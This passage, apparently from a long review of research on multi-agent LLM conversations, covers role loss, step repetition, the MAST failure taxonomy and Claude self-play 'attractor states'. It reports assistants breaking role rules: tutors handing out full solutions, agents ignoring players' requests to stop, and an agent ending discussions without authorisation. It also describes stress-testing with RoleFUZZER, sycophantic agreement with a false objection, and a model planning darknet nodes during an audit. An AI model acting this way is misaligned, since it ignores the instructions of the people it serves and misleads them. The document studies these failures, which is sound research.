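The researchers showed the model 735 real conversations, each eight turns long, and asked after every turn whether the user would give up. Without a push, the model predicted that the user would leave early in 48% of the conversations. With a push of strength α = 0.3, this rose to 67%. But the model picked the exact turn in at most 5.9% of conversations at any strength, and with the strongest push it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first turn.

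The push made the model more likely to leave the conversation, which supports the idea that continuing a conversation is part of the assistant's role. It barely improved the timing of the model's exits. The model may be unable to judge when a person would leave, or the text may not show when a person is about to lose patience. Strong pushes also exaggerated other behaviour. When the model played a confused mathematics student, it expressed doubt in 57% of messages, compared with 34% for real students.

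### A monitor for the simulated user

Another option is to check each message before it goes out instead of changing the model. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing whether assistants keep to the rules of a role, such as tutor or job interviewer, when users press them to break those rules. GPT-5-mini plays the user. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a monitor, checking every user message before the tested assistant receives it.

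The monitor looks for several failures found in conversations between agents. It flags a user that repeats an earlier message almost word for word, confuses its role, complies unnaturally, or thanks the assistant and wraps up before its problem is solved. The simulator then has to rewrite the message, and after three failed attempts the program ends the conversation.

An agreeable user model could either end a chat early or never end it, because it accepts the first reasonable answer and then has nothing left to ask.

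The monitor had 16% of the user messages revised, but it also rejects messages that are too long or too formal, so this figure doesn't measure role loss alone. Human raters judged that 95.3% of the messages in a sample of finished conversations kept the user's role acceptably, though Ghate and colleagues didn't have them rate a version without the monitor. GPT-5-mini both wrote the faulty messages and caught them, so it could evidently recognise many of its own slips when a prompt told it what to look for. The slips therefore seem more likely to come from a default habit than from an inability to understand the role.

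The tested assistants also fell back on defaults, though not all on the same one. In 83.6% of its conversations as a tutor, Qwen3-32B clearly broke its rule against giving students the complete solution, which Ghate and colleagues attribute to its training to be helpful. In a fantasy game, the assistants had to play a villain who never breaks character but respects a player's request to stop. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it ignored such requests in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's more common failure was breaking character, which it did in 73%. RoleFUZZER searches for users who will cause a breach, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see.

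## The Berkeley failure study: repeated steps and disobeyed roles

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, collected records of agents working on programming, mathematics and everyday computer tasks. They catalogued whatever went wrong, whereas the hotel negotiations and the tests of simulated users were built to look for particular failures. They named the catalogue MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Repeated steps are its most common entry and disobeyed roles are among its rarest, which is surprising given the Salesforce results.

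### From 150 traces to 1,642

Six experts first read 150 traces, the full records of single runs, from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of failures, noted what they saw, and compared it across systems. They stopped when further reading revealed nothing new. The result was 14 failure modes in three categories.

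Three annotators then labelled traces separately, five at a time. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The annotators reached a high kappa of 0.88. But they had labelled only 15 traces and had just settled the definitions together, so people working only from the written definitions would probably agree less.

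OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. On a test set, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had marked 83% of the failures it reported. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama-7B, all from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the traces came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, two programs that imitate a software company.

Five of the 14 modes concern how agents converse:

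| Failure mode | What the agent does | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Redoes a finished step without need | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Carries on because it doesn't recognise that the conversation should end | 12.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Ignored input | Disregards what another agent has said | 1.9% |
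| Disobeyed role | Steps outside its assigned duties, perhaps acting like another agent | 1.5% |

The shares of all 14 modes add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not of runs. In three sets of runs on AG2, the labeller, o1, found an average of 2.2 to 3.1 failures per run. If other systems had similar averages and o1 marked each mode at most once per run, about 35 to 48% of runs contained a repeated step, and 3 to 5% contained a disobeyed role.

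Cemri and colleagues put repetition, termination and disobeyed roles in a category called "system design issues", which accounts for 44% of all failures. The category is named after a cause, but the labeller saw only the traces, so the 44% is not evidence that system design caused these failures. The researchers also list the model's limitations among the possible reasons for disobeyed instructions.

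In some cases the design is plainly at fault. In one AG2 run, the problem was about Monica making bows from ribbon, but it gave neither the amount of ribbon nor the size of the bows. The assistant correctly said that it couldn't be solved. The other agent told it to continue and to put any answer in a box. When the assistant repeated that it lacked information, it received exactly the same message, so the program was probably sending a stock reply.

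Cemri and colleagues later rewrote the prompt for such problems. The new version told the assistant to return "None" when data were missing and to check its answer before finishing. Accuracy on 200 problems rose from 84.8% to 89.8% with GPT-4, and from 84.3% to 89.0% with GPT-4o. The "None" instruction may explain only part of the gain, since the researchers changed several instructions at once.

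### Why disobeyed roles are rare

A rate of 3 to 5% is roughly in line with that of the best models in the Salesforce negotiations. But many of the MAST traces came from GPT-4o, which lost its role far more often in those negotiations. Something about the Berkeley systems must have made role loss rarer or harder to see.

The Salesforce judge checked only for echoing, while MAST's definition of disobeying a role covers any breach of an agent's duties. In ChatDev, for instance, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. This counts as a breach even though the product officer never claimed to be the chief executive.

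On the other hand, a labeller can easily miss a role change between colleagues who share a goal. A programmer who proposes a better design seems helpful even if design is another agent's job, whereas a hotel guest who welcomes the staff is obviously confused. The colleagues' roles are also close to what chat training prepares a model for. Lu and colleagues found that the reviewer role is close to the default assistant, and programmers and testers also mainly handle practical requests. A model in one of these roles could therefore drift back towards the assistant while still doing its job.

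The workflow matters too. ChatDev has pairs of agents talk through each part of the job, while MetaGPT passes the work along an assembly line with written procedures. Cemri and colleagues ran two open-weight models in both systems, with 100 runs for each combination. The table shows how many runs had each failure.

| Model and framework | Disobeyed role | Step repetition | Unaware of termination |
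|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B in ChatDev | 45 | 97 | 97 |
| CodeLlama-7B in MetaGPT | 12 | 99 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in ChatDev | 4 | 96 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in MetaGPT | 1 | 35 | 3 |

With CodeLlama, the assembly line had about a quarter as many runs with disobeyed roles as the paired conversations. Replacing CodeLlama with the larger Qwen model made an even bigger difference. Both models are chat-tuned, so missing capability explains CodeLlama's failures better than assistant habits do, although the two models also had different training.

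Agents that share a goal can still swap roles when no workflow fixes who does what. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, had a Designer and a Programmer work on a small game for up to 10,000 rounds, with no stages and no manager. They tested 12 pairings of open-weight models, and in two of them the agents swapped roles after a few rounds. One pair was two copies of Gemma 3 27B, and the other was Llama 3.2 3B with DeepSeek-R1 14B.

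### The case for blaming the design

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent systems to organisations, where capable people can still fail if the structure is bad. Their main evidence comes from ChatDev, whose agents include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. They kept GPT-4o as the model and changed the rest of the system.

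The researchers first rewrote the role prompts. The product officer had been ending discussions with the CEO before covering all the task's constraints, so the new prompts gave the CEO the last word. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

Their second change replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence of stages with a loop. The agents could finish only when the CTO confirmed that they had dealt with every review, or when they reached a maximum number of rounds. The success rate rose to 40.6%, 15.6 percentage points above the original. The researchers describe this change as a check against the high-level goal of the task. ChatDev's reviewers had often made only superficial checks, such as whether a chess program compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

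The evidence for these gains is weak, since they amount to three and five additional successes on 32 tasks. The standard error of the larger difference is about 12 points if the runs are treated as independent, so chance could explain it. ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the problems on HumanEval, the test of short programs, and the two changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 points. Giving the CEO the last word may not explain all of the first gain, because the new prompts also told the tester to look for unusual cases. Similarly, the loop gave the agents more attempts as well as a stricter check.

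The runs with open-weight models also count against the view that design matters more than the model. Across all 14 modes, CodeLlama produced 801 labelled failures in ChatDev and 580 in MetaGPT, while Qwen produced 293 and 213. Switching from CodeLlama to Qwen reduced failures by 63% in either framework, while switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT reduced them by only 27 or 28% with either model. CodeLlama was a weak model, which makes the effect of the model look large. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

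Even the failures that MAST attributes to system design depend on the model. MetaGPT had 39% fewer of them with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its design was the same. The evidence supports the more modest claim that a better design can help while the model stays fixed.

Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats will prevent such misunderstandings, because agents misunderstood each other even when they shared a framework and wrote in ordinary language. They think agents often fail to work out what their partner needs to know, and note that models are generally not pre-trained for this kind of exchange. In one example, an agent that handled phone services didn't tell its supervisor what username format it needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing.

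This remark describes a capability that is missing because the training left something out. A dialogue prior could still contribute to the 6.8% of failures in which an agent didn't ask for clarification, because chat training mostly rewards answering the question as asked. Design can also contribute, since CAMEL's stricter prompt banned questions.

Ignored input accounts for only 1.9% of failures, which fits a habit among agents of answering every message. But labellers may not count cases where an agent thanks its partner for a suggestion and then doesn't act on it.

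### Whether repetition needs a partner

In MAST's step repetition, an agent does the work and then does it again, unlike in CAMEL's repeated instructions. In one trace from HyperAgent, a system for fixing software, the planning agent said it would start by examining the code and reproducing an error, and later repeated this word for word. The agent that searched the code also repeated its own plan. Neither agent was echoing its partner, and neither had received thanks or praise that called for a reply.

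Repetition was also almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Cemri and colleagues compared the two in ChatDev and MetaGPT. Their percentages fit 30 runs of each system, which would mean that agents repeated a step in 4 of 22 successful runs and 8 of 38 failed ones. The researchers consider unawareness of termination more serious because it appeared only in failed runs. But it appeared in just four, and if it were unrelated to success, all four would still be failed runs about 15% of the time.

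These 30 runs of ChatDev probably used GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o repeated a step in only 6 of them, whereas Qwen did so in 96 of 100, although on a different set of tasks. ChatDev's workflow may encourage repetition, but it evidently doesn't force every model to repeat itself.

An agent working alone can also repeat itself. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had single agents look for the causes of computer outages. Each agent alternated between reasoning and calling a tool, for example to read a log. The researchers applied MAST to the traces and found that some agents called the same tools repeatedly. GPT-OSS-120B had a repetition rate of about 12%. Some agents also abandoned their plans, which the researchers attribute partly to forgetting earlier steps as the input grew.

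As a remedy, the researchers had a separate program, rather than the model, record which parts of the computer system the agent had examined and choose where it should look next. By default, the agent could examine the same part at most five times. With this program, GPT-5.1's score for naming the right cause in at least two of three attempts rose from 11.4% to 88.6%. When the researchers only described the procedure in the prompt, the score was 2.9%.

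This supports the system-design position better than the ChatDev experiment does, because the gain was much larger and the model more recent. The program also selected the evidence given to GPT-5.1, so less repetition can explain only part of the improvement. The prompt's failure suggests that GPT-5.1 had trouble keeping track of a long procedure, a missing capability that the design made up for.

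*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents, tools and history, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers, most of them at Salesforce, compare their taxonomy of failures with MAST and attribute step repetition to shared context, stating that it does not arise when each agent holds its own. If they are right, a developer could prevent it by giving every agent a separate history.

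Their own examples make this hard to accept. Some agents repeatedly asked a colleague for the same information after hearing that it was unavailable. In teams that took on new members during the work, this could turn into endless rounds of questions, and the team never submitted anything. In the taxonomy, this behaviour falls under delegation and corresponds to MAST's "ignored input", but the agents were still repeating a finished step. Jha and colleagues' agents also had separate histories. This didn't stop them from repeating their own requests, though it may stop an agent from redoing what a colleague has done.

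Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues found no case in which one of these same agents went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although that kind of repetition would have been useful.

Repetition becomes a conversational failure when each reply gives the other agent a reason to continue, or when the program requires another message after the work is done.

### A solved problem that stayed under discussion

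A short programming discussion shows how the second case can arise. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of agents take turns discussing a problem. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, from the Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 family, and read the same growing transcript. In the published example, three agents called Nova, Agent_2 and Riven had to solve "Two Sum", a programming exercise that asks for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a given sum. The task guaranteed that every list had exactly one solution.

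In the first round, Agent_2 suggested storing the numbers in a lookup table. Nova opened the second round with a correct program that did this. Agent_2 called it a good implementation of the idea and said it was glad to have helped. Riven asked what would happen if the list was empty or contained the same number twice.

The worry about duplicates was mistaken. Suppose the list is 3, 3 and the target is 6. Nova's program stores the position of the first 3, reads the second, finds the first in the table, and returns both positions. Nova nevertheless agreed that duplicates were a crucial concern. Its revised program handled them as before and added only a check for an empty list, which the task had ruled out. Agent_2 praised the "refined solution" and thanked everyone. Riven thought a faster method might exist, although no method can guarantee an answer without reading the numbers.

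The solution appeared in the fourth of nine messages, and the last five added nothing that the task required. The discussion continued because the program always ran three rounds, every agent had to speak in each, and no agent could end it early. Riven's objections came partly from its instructions, because the researchers' template required the last agent in every group to have an aggressive personality.

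The design doesn't explain why Agent_2 filled its turns with praise when it could have said "No change" or tested the program on an example. A dialogue prior plausibly explains both the praise and Nova's acceptance of a false objection, though Nova may also have failed to see that the objection was false.

In another example, three agents had to test the numbers 0 to 4 as solutions to an equation. They tested 0 and 1 correctly, used the wrong formula for 2, and never tested 3 or 4. At the start of the third round, one agent announced that the group had ruled out everything except 0, and the others used their last turns to give thanks and express regret about not contributing more. The correct answer was 0 and 4. The agents had enough turns to finish, so the fixed number of rounds can't explain why they stopped checking. They apparently lost track of what they still had to test.

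Larger groups can also become more polite. Li, Gu and colleagues compared how groups of different sizes discussed a philosophy question. Groups of two or three agents stayed focused, but groups of four or five filled the discussion with apologies, acknowledgements and redundant praise. This observation comes from a single question and Llama 3.1 70B, so it may not hold for other tasks or models.

### Whether stronger models repeat less

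Qwen repeated itself far less than CodeLlama in MetaGPT, but almost as often in ChatDev. The results of the Designer–Programmer experiment were even more mixed. Basu and colleagues asked each pair to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci" in C and counted the rounds in which the agents repeated themselves. They call this repetition "echoing", but the Salesforce researchers use the term differently.

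| Designer and Programmer | Rounds of repetition | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-R1 7B | 9,730 | never |
| Qwen 3 30B and DeepSeek-R1 7B | 9,678 | lost after 3 rounds |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, two copies | 7,655 | kept from start to finish |
| Llama 3.2 3B, two copies | 92 | never |
| Llama 3.3, two copies | none | lost after 69 rounds |
| Gemma 3 27B, two copies | none | never |

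The pair of 70-billion-parameter models repeated itself in more than 80 times as many rounds as the pair of 3-billion-parameter models. It was also the only one of the 12 pairs to keep a correct program to the end. The counts don't account for any differences in conversation length, and the researchers used only one task, with two runs for each pair. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that larger models repeat less.

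Repetition may have helped the DeepSeek pair. The pair had a correct program in the first round and no way to declare the task finished, so from then on the two agents mostly exchanged instructions for compiling and running it. Three other pairs also began with a correct program but drifted away from it and never returned. In most cases where a pair drifted, the Designer changed the subject. Its prompt required it to respond with design suggestions, even after the design was good enough.

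The two copies of Gemma 3 never produced a correct program, but they still ended their conversation with "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!" A polite ending was a less reliable sign of success here than thousands of repeated messages.

Basu and colleagues suggest that developers could use repetition as one of several signals for stopping a conversation. This signal would have worked well for the DeepSeek pair, which had a correct program and was repeating itself. It would probably have come too late for Qwen 3 and its partner, which had lost their correct program after three rounds.

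## Models left to talk without a task

The Designer and the Programmer could get their game wrong, lose a working version or fail to notice that they had finished, so a lack of skill could always explain part of what they did. Some researchers remove the task. They connect two copies of the same model, which is called *self-play*, and tell them to talk about whatever they like to see what happens. No answer can be wrong, and small talk is well within the models' abilities. If the agents still end up exchanging thanks, the likely causes are their training and the program that keeps them talking.

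The method has two weaknesses. First, ending a conversation is a skill that a model may lack. Second, a model without a task may not behave as it normally does. Lu and colleagues found that questions about a model's own nature push it away from its usual assistant character, and two models with nothing to do tend to ask each other such questions.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known case is in the system card (a report on a model's testing) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the agents soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit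 words, emoji or messages of blank space. In one, both agents wrote "Namaste", then one sent "[Silence]" and the other "[Perfect stillness]".

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system keeps moving towards from different starting points.

The card gives word counts for 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, or about three times a turn. "Eternal" appeared in all but one. The averages for emoji are less reliable. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, which accounts for nearly 14 of the 15.

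The 90 to 100% figure applies only to the philosophical phase. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) gives a rate of over 90% for the whole progression, but Anthropic reports only that "most" conversations had spiritual endings.

In a variation, the agents could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. The philosophy and the thanks look like tendencies of the model, since they appeared even when the agents could leave. The near-empty messages seem to occur only when the program requires another reply after both agents have finished, because a blank message is then the closest an agent can get to silence. The option to leave may also have changed the conversation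 by suggesting that it was supposed to end.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached the same state even when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific job or role, it reached that state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one test, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude Opus 4 started by planning a network of darknet nodes and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

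According to Anthropic, the state emerged without intentional training for it. Training could still be the cause, because it can have unintended effects, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Each model was told to act freely and again had 200 conversations with itself, each 30 turns long.

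Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Claude Mythos Preview's. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, and Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience.

The endings changed too. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations with cosmic affirmations and symbols, but this ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Newer models still ended their conversations poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 66% of its conversations by trading single emoji, and Opus 4.6 finished 57% that way. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

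In one of these conversations, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised that if the other sent another symbol, it would not reply. The other thanked it for "taking on the holding" and agreed to stop there, but the next message was a turtle emoji.

These agents described their situation more accurately than Claudius and Seymour Cash did in their all-night chats, because their conversation really couldn't end before 30 turns. It is therefore a poor explanation of Mythos Preview's endings to say that the agents failed to notice nothing was left to do. A better explanation is that they had to reply, although they could have sent blank messages and usually kept talking instead.

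Training evidently has a large effect on the style of these endings. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. Opus 4.6 again ended most of its conversations with emoji. Anthropic is unsure whether such differences amount to personalities or are only trained habits of style. It also found that models sometimes invented a small joint project but dropped it within a few turns.

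Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no self-play experiment in its contents, so it doesn't show whether the pattern changed again.

### Debates without a right answer

Ko and Geiping compared models from several companies by having pairs of agents discuss 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. One agent's system prompt told it to believe in the case for a proposal and the other's told it to believe in the case against, so the agents did have something to do. But the questions had no correct answer, and the agents didn't have to reach a decision. Some pairs ran on the same model (self-play) and others on two different models (mixed pairs).

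To compare where conversations ended up, the researchers turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted the topic's average embedding from each one, so that two replies about zoos would not look alike simply because both mention animals. A model's last reply on a topic is its endpoint.

Ko and Geiping use a basin separation score to test whether each model has its own region of endpoints, which they call a basin. For model A, the score is

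S(A) = min D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and their centre, so it measures how spread out they are. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of another model B, and the formula uses the B that gives the smallest value. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers take scores above 1 as a sign that each model's region is separate from the nearest other model's.

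That conclusion doesn't follow, because the score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance d² between their centres. The score is therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + d²) / W(A)

Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and a model with widely scattered endpoints could score less than 2 even if its centre was far from every other model's. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are each other's nearest neighbours, so both scores use the same distance. Gemini Flash scores 4.08 and GPT-4o mini 2.05 because Gemini Flash's endpoints are half as spread out.

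Other checks give better support for the idea that models have characteristic endpoints. Self-play conversations started in the same region and moved apart by model over the 20 turns. Repeats of some conversations with different random seeds ended in similar places. The models also separated when both agents were neutral discussants with no side to defend. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the endpoints form groups, grouping by model scored 0.07 and grouping by topic scored −0.03. The score for models is only slightly above zero because their endpoints overlap considerably.

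The word "attractor" suits some models better than others. If a model has one state that it always moves towards, its replies on different topics should become more alike. By the last turn, the spread across topics had fallen for only three models, to 60% of its initial value for Gemini Flash, 63% for GPT-4o mini and 87% for Qwen 3.5. It had grown for the other five.

### Rising admiration

Ko and Geiping also measured how the tone of the conversations changed. One program estimated how likely each of 28 labels, including admiration and gratitude, was to apply to each sentence. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, estimated how much of each message was social filler that added nothing to the argument. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

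| Model | Admiration | Gratitude | Social filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.059 to 0.213 | 0.007 to 0.107 | 0.025 to 0.430 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.064 to 0.161 | 0.013 to 0.183 | 0.015 to 0.506 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.026 to 0.136 | 0.004 to 0.082 | 0.013 to 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.046 to 0.097 | 0.005 to 0.101 | 0.024 to 0.270 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.037 to 0.029 | 0.010 to 0.016 | 0.033 to 0.108 |
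| Nemotron | 0.028 to 0.019 | 0.006 to 0.005 | 0.016 to 0.314 |

Admiration rose strongly for Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, and fell slightly for Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. By the end, about half of what GPT-4o mini wrote was filler.

The published tables don't show whether these figures come from self-play or mixed pairs. The paper's definitions suggest self-play, but the averages don't quite match the self-play figures in its main text. For example, the two values for Claude Haiku's remarks about the conversation itself are 0.345 and 0.331. Qwen's late figures may be less reliable because errors at the company hosting the model interrupted at least some of its conversations.

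The models whose admiration rose most were also the ones whose replies on different topics became more alike. This assumes that the Gemini model, which the paper calls Flash in one analysis and Flash Lite in the other, is the same in both. The replies may have become more alike because two agents thanking each other for an enriching exchange sound much the same whether they started with zoos or with taxes.

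As the debates went on, Nemotron's agents agreed with each other more but complimented each other less. On a scale from −1 to 1, their agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.90, the highest of any model, while the judge's score for flattery fell from 0.40 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chat training may teach agreement and praise separately, since a single habit of pleasing the partner would usually make both rise together. A developer who removes the compliments therefore can't assume that the agents will disagree more.

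A debate could also end much as Claude Opus 4's free conversations did. In a debate of only ten turns, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 began by answering each other's arguments and ended with messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." Anthropic had found no spiritual bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onwards, but it had defined them by their all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, so it might have put a quiet ending like this one in another category.

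### Which models pull and which yield

When two different models talked, Ko and Geiping measured how far each had moved towards its partner's usual endpoint:

α = (m − s) · v / ‖v‖²

Here s is the model's endpoint in self-play, m is its endpoint with this partner, and v is the line from s to the partner's self-play endpoint. If α is 0, the model hasn't moved towards its partner. If α is 1, it has moved the whole distance, although it may also have moved in other directions.

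| Model | Average pull towards the partner (α) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 |

Claude Haiku moved the least and GPT-4.1 nano the most, although GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini. Haiku moved each of its five partners more than they moved it, but the difference with Qwen was within the margin of error. On average, the final replies of a mixed pair were 24% closer together than the endpoints the two models reached when each talked to a copy of itself.

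Some of this pull would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play endpoint happened to fall unusually far from the partner's, a second run would probably land somewhat closer, and the formula would count the difference as a pull. This effect is largest for models whose endpoints vary a lot from run to run. The researchers don't report α for two self-play runs of the same model, which would be a useful baseline.

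The results for Haiku and Gemini Flash should hold despite this problem, provided that a model whose endpoints vary between topics also varies between runs. Haiku has the lowest α in the table, even though its widely spread endpoints should have inflated it. Gemini Flash's endpoints are the most tightly grouped, so chance can account for little of its α of 0.54. The high values for Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano are less certain because their endpoints are the most widely spread among these seven models.

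In the transcript of a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku repeatedly stopped to ask whether the agents had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too, but it kept agreeing with Haiku, including with the warning about easy agreement.

Praise spread in a similar way. Gemini Flash Lite's partners flattered more than they did with copies of themselves, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok's and Nemotron's partners expressed less gratitude than they did with copies of themselves. The tone of a conversation therefore depends on both models, and a developer could make a warm model less effusive by pairing it with a cooler one.

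### Amplification or repetition

A common explanation for these endings is that each agent replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares Claude's conversations with itself to an image generator that repeatedly works from its own output. A bias almost invisible in one picture can become a caricature after many rounds. If Claude has a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss, a long conversation could magnify it in the same way.

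As an invented illustration, suppose that warmth has a numerical scale, the first message scores 1, and each reply is 10% warmer than the message before it. The warmth after n replies is then 1.1ⁿ:

| Replies | Both agents add 10% | One adds 10%, the other removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 0.86 |

A reader of a single reply would hardly notice a 10% increase in warmth, but the thirtieth reply is more than 17 times as warm as the opening. The last column shows how one cooler partner can stop the growth. In a real conversation, the growth would have to level off because there are limited ways to express warmth.

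A rise in warmth doesn't prove that agents amplify each other. They could instead be responding to each other's tone while returning to a default level of warmth set by training. Suppose that level is 10 and each reply closes a fifth of the remaining gap. A conversation that started at 1 would reach about 9 after ten replies. If a conversation started above the default level, amplification would make it warmer still, while a return to the default would cool it. Researchers could test this by writing the first few messages themselves. Ko and Geiping started all the models from the same neutral opening on each topic, so their results fit either account.

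A model's replies can also escalate when its partner does nothing to amplify them. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview responded to a user who repeatedly sent only the word "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, the model usually began a story, a series of fun facts or a newsletter, which became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story followed 11 animals on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or just "hi".

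The user's messages never changed, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies. The "hi" conversations produced adventure stories rather than gratitude, but the replies escalated and then became almost empty, as Claude Opus 4's did in self-play, without a second agent to return the enthusiasm. A growing history can therefore be enough to produce this pattern, although this doesn't rule out amplification between agents.

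Plain repetition is an even simpler explanation. As in AutoGen's gratitude loop, a text predictor may keep giving thanks simply because its input is already full of them. In work that Ko and Geiping cite, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The texts settled into a cycle of two versions, each a paraphrase of the other. The models had no conversation partner, so politeness can't explain the cycle. Wang and colleagues attribute it to next-word prediction reinforcing itself.

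Repetition explains why two agents might end up swapping the same emoji. It explains the build-up less well, because a conversation that cycles between two versions of a message never becomes more intense. A text predictor could also continue a trend, but that doesn't explain what starts the trend.

The debates offer a rough way to separate the two accounts. In conversations involving GPT models, Gemini and Nemotron, the overlap in wording between consecutive replies rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. If repetition produced the warmth, the models that repeated themselves most should have become the warmest. But Nemotron's gratitude stayed below 0.01 despite heavy repetition, while Claude Haiku's rose from almost nothing to 0.10 with little repeated wording. Repetition therefore seems to preserve a conversation's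 existing tone rather than create it.

### What the differences between models show

Training is the most likely reason that the models' conversations developed differently within each experiment. The models had the same kind of prompt and the same number of turns, so the program can't explain the differences, though it may explain why nearly all of the conversations continued past their natural end. Ability doesn't explain the differences well either, because no model needed special skill to stay on the subject or leave out the compliments.

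But "training" covers several stages, from the first pass over web text to the example conversations and the rewards for preferred replies. The rewards are an obvious possible cause of the compliments, since people tend to like praise. Grok and Nemotron are also chat-tuned, though, and their flattery declined over the debates, so chat training doesn't necessarily make praise build up. Comparing Claude models can't show which stage is responsible, because a new generation can differ from the last in its web text, examples and rewards at once.

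Other models' conversations vary just as much. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes copies of one model that drafted policy and corrected the figures in each other's tables, without discussing philosophy. Another model's conversations moved from AI experience to increasingly grand metaphors, then to goodbyes that took up 30 to 50% of the turns.

The same post also describes a more direct test of whether a strange conversation can knock a model out of its chat training and back into "base model mode", in which it repeats patterns or writes gibberish. The test uses Olmo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at different points in training. Some of the Olmo conversations fell into an exact two-message loop, much like the paraphrasing cycle, starting between the second and 11th turns. The repeated messages were empty assistant phrases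 beginning "Thank you for", which a model that had completely lost its chat training would be unlikely to write. The loop could come from next-word prediction and its wording from chat training.

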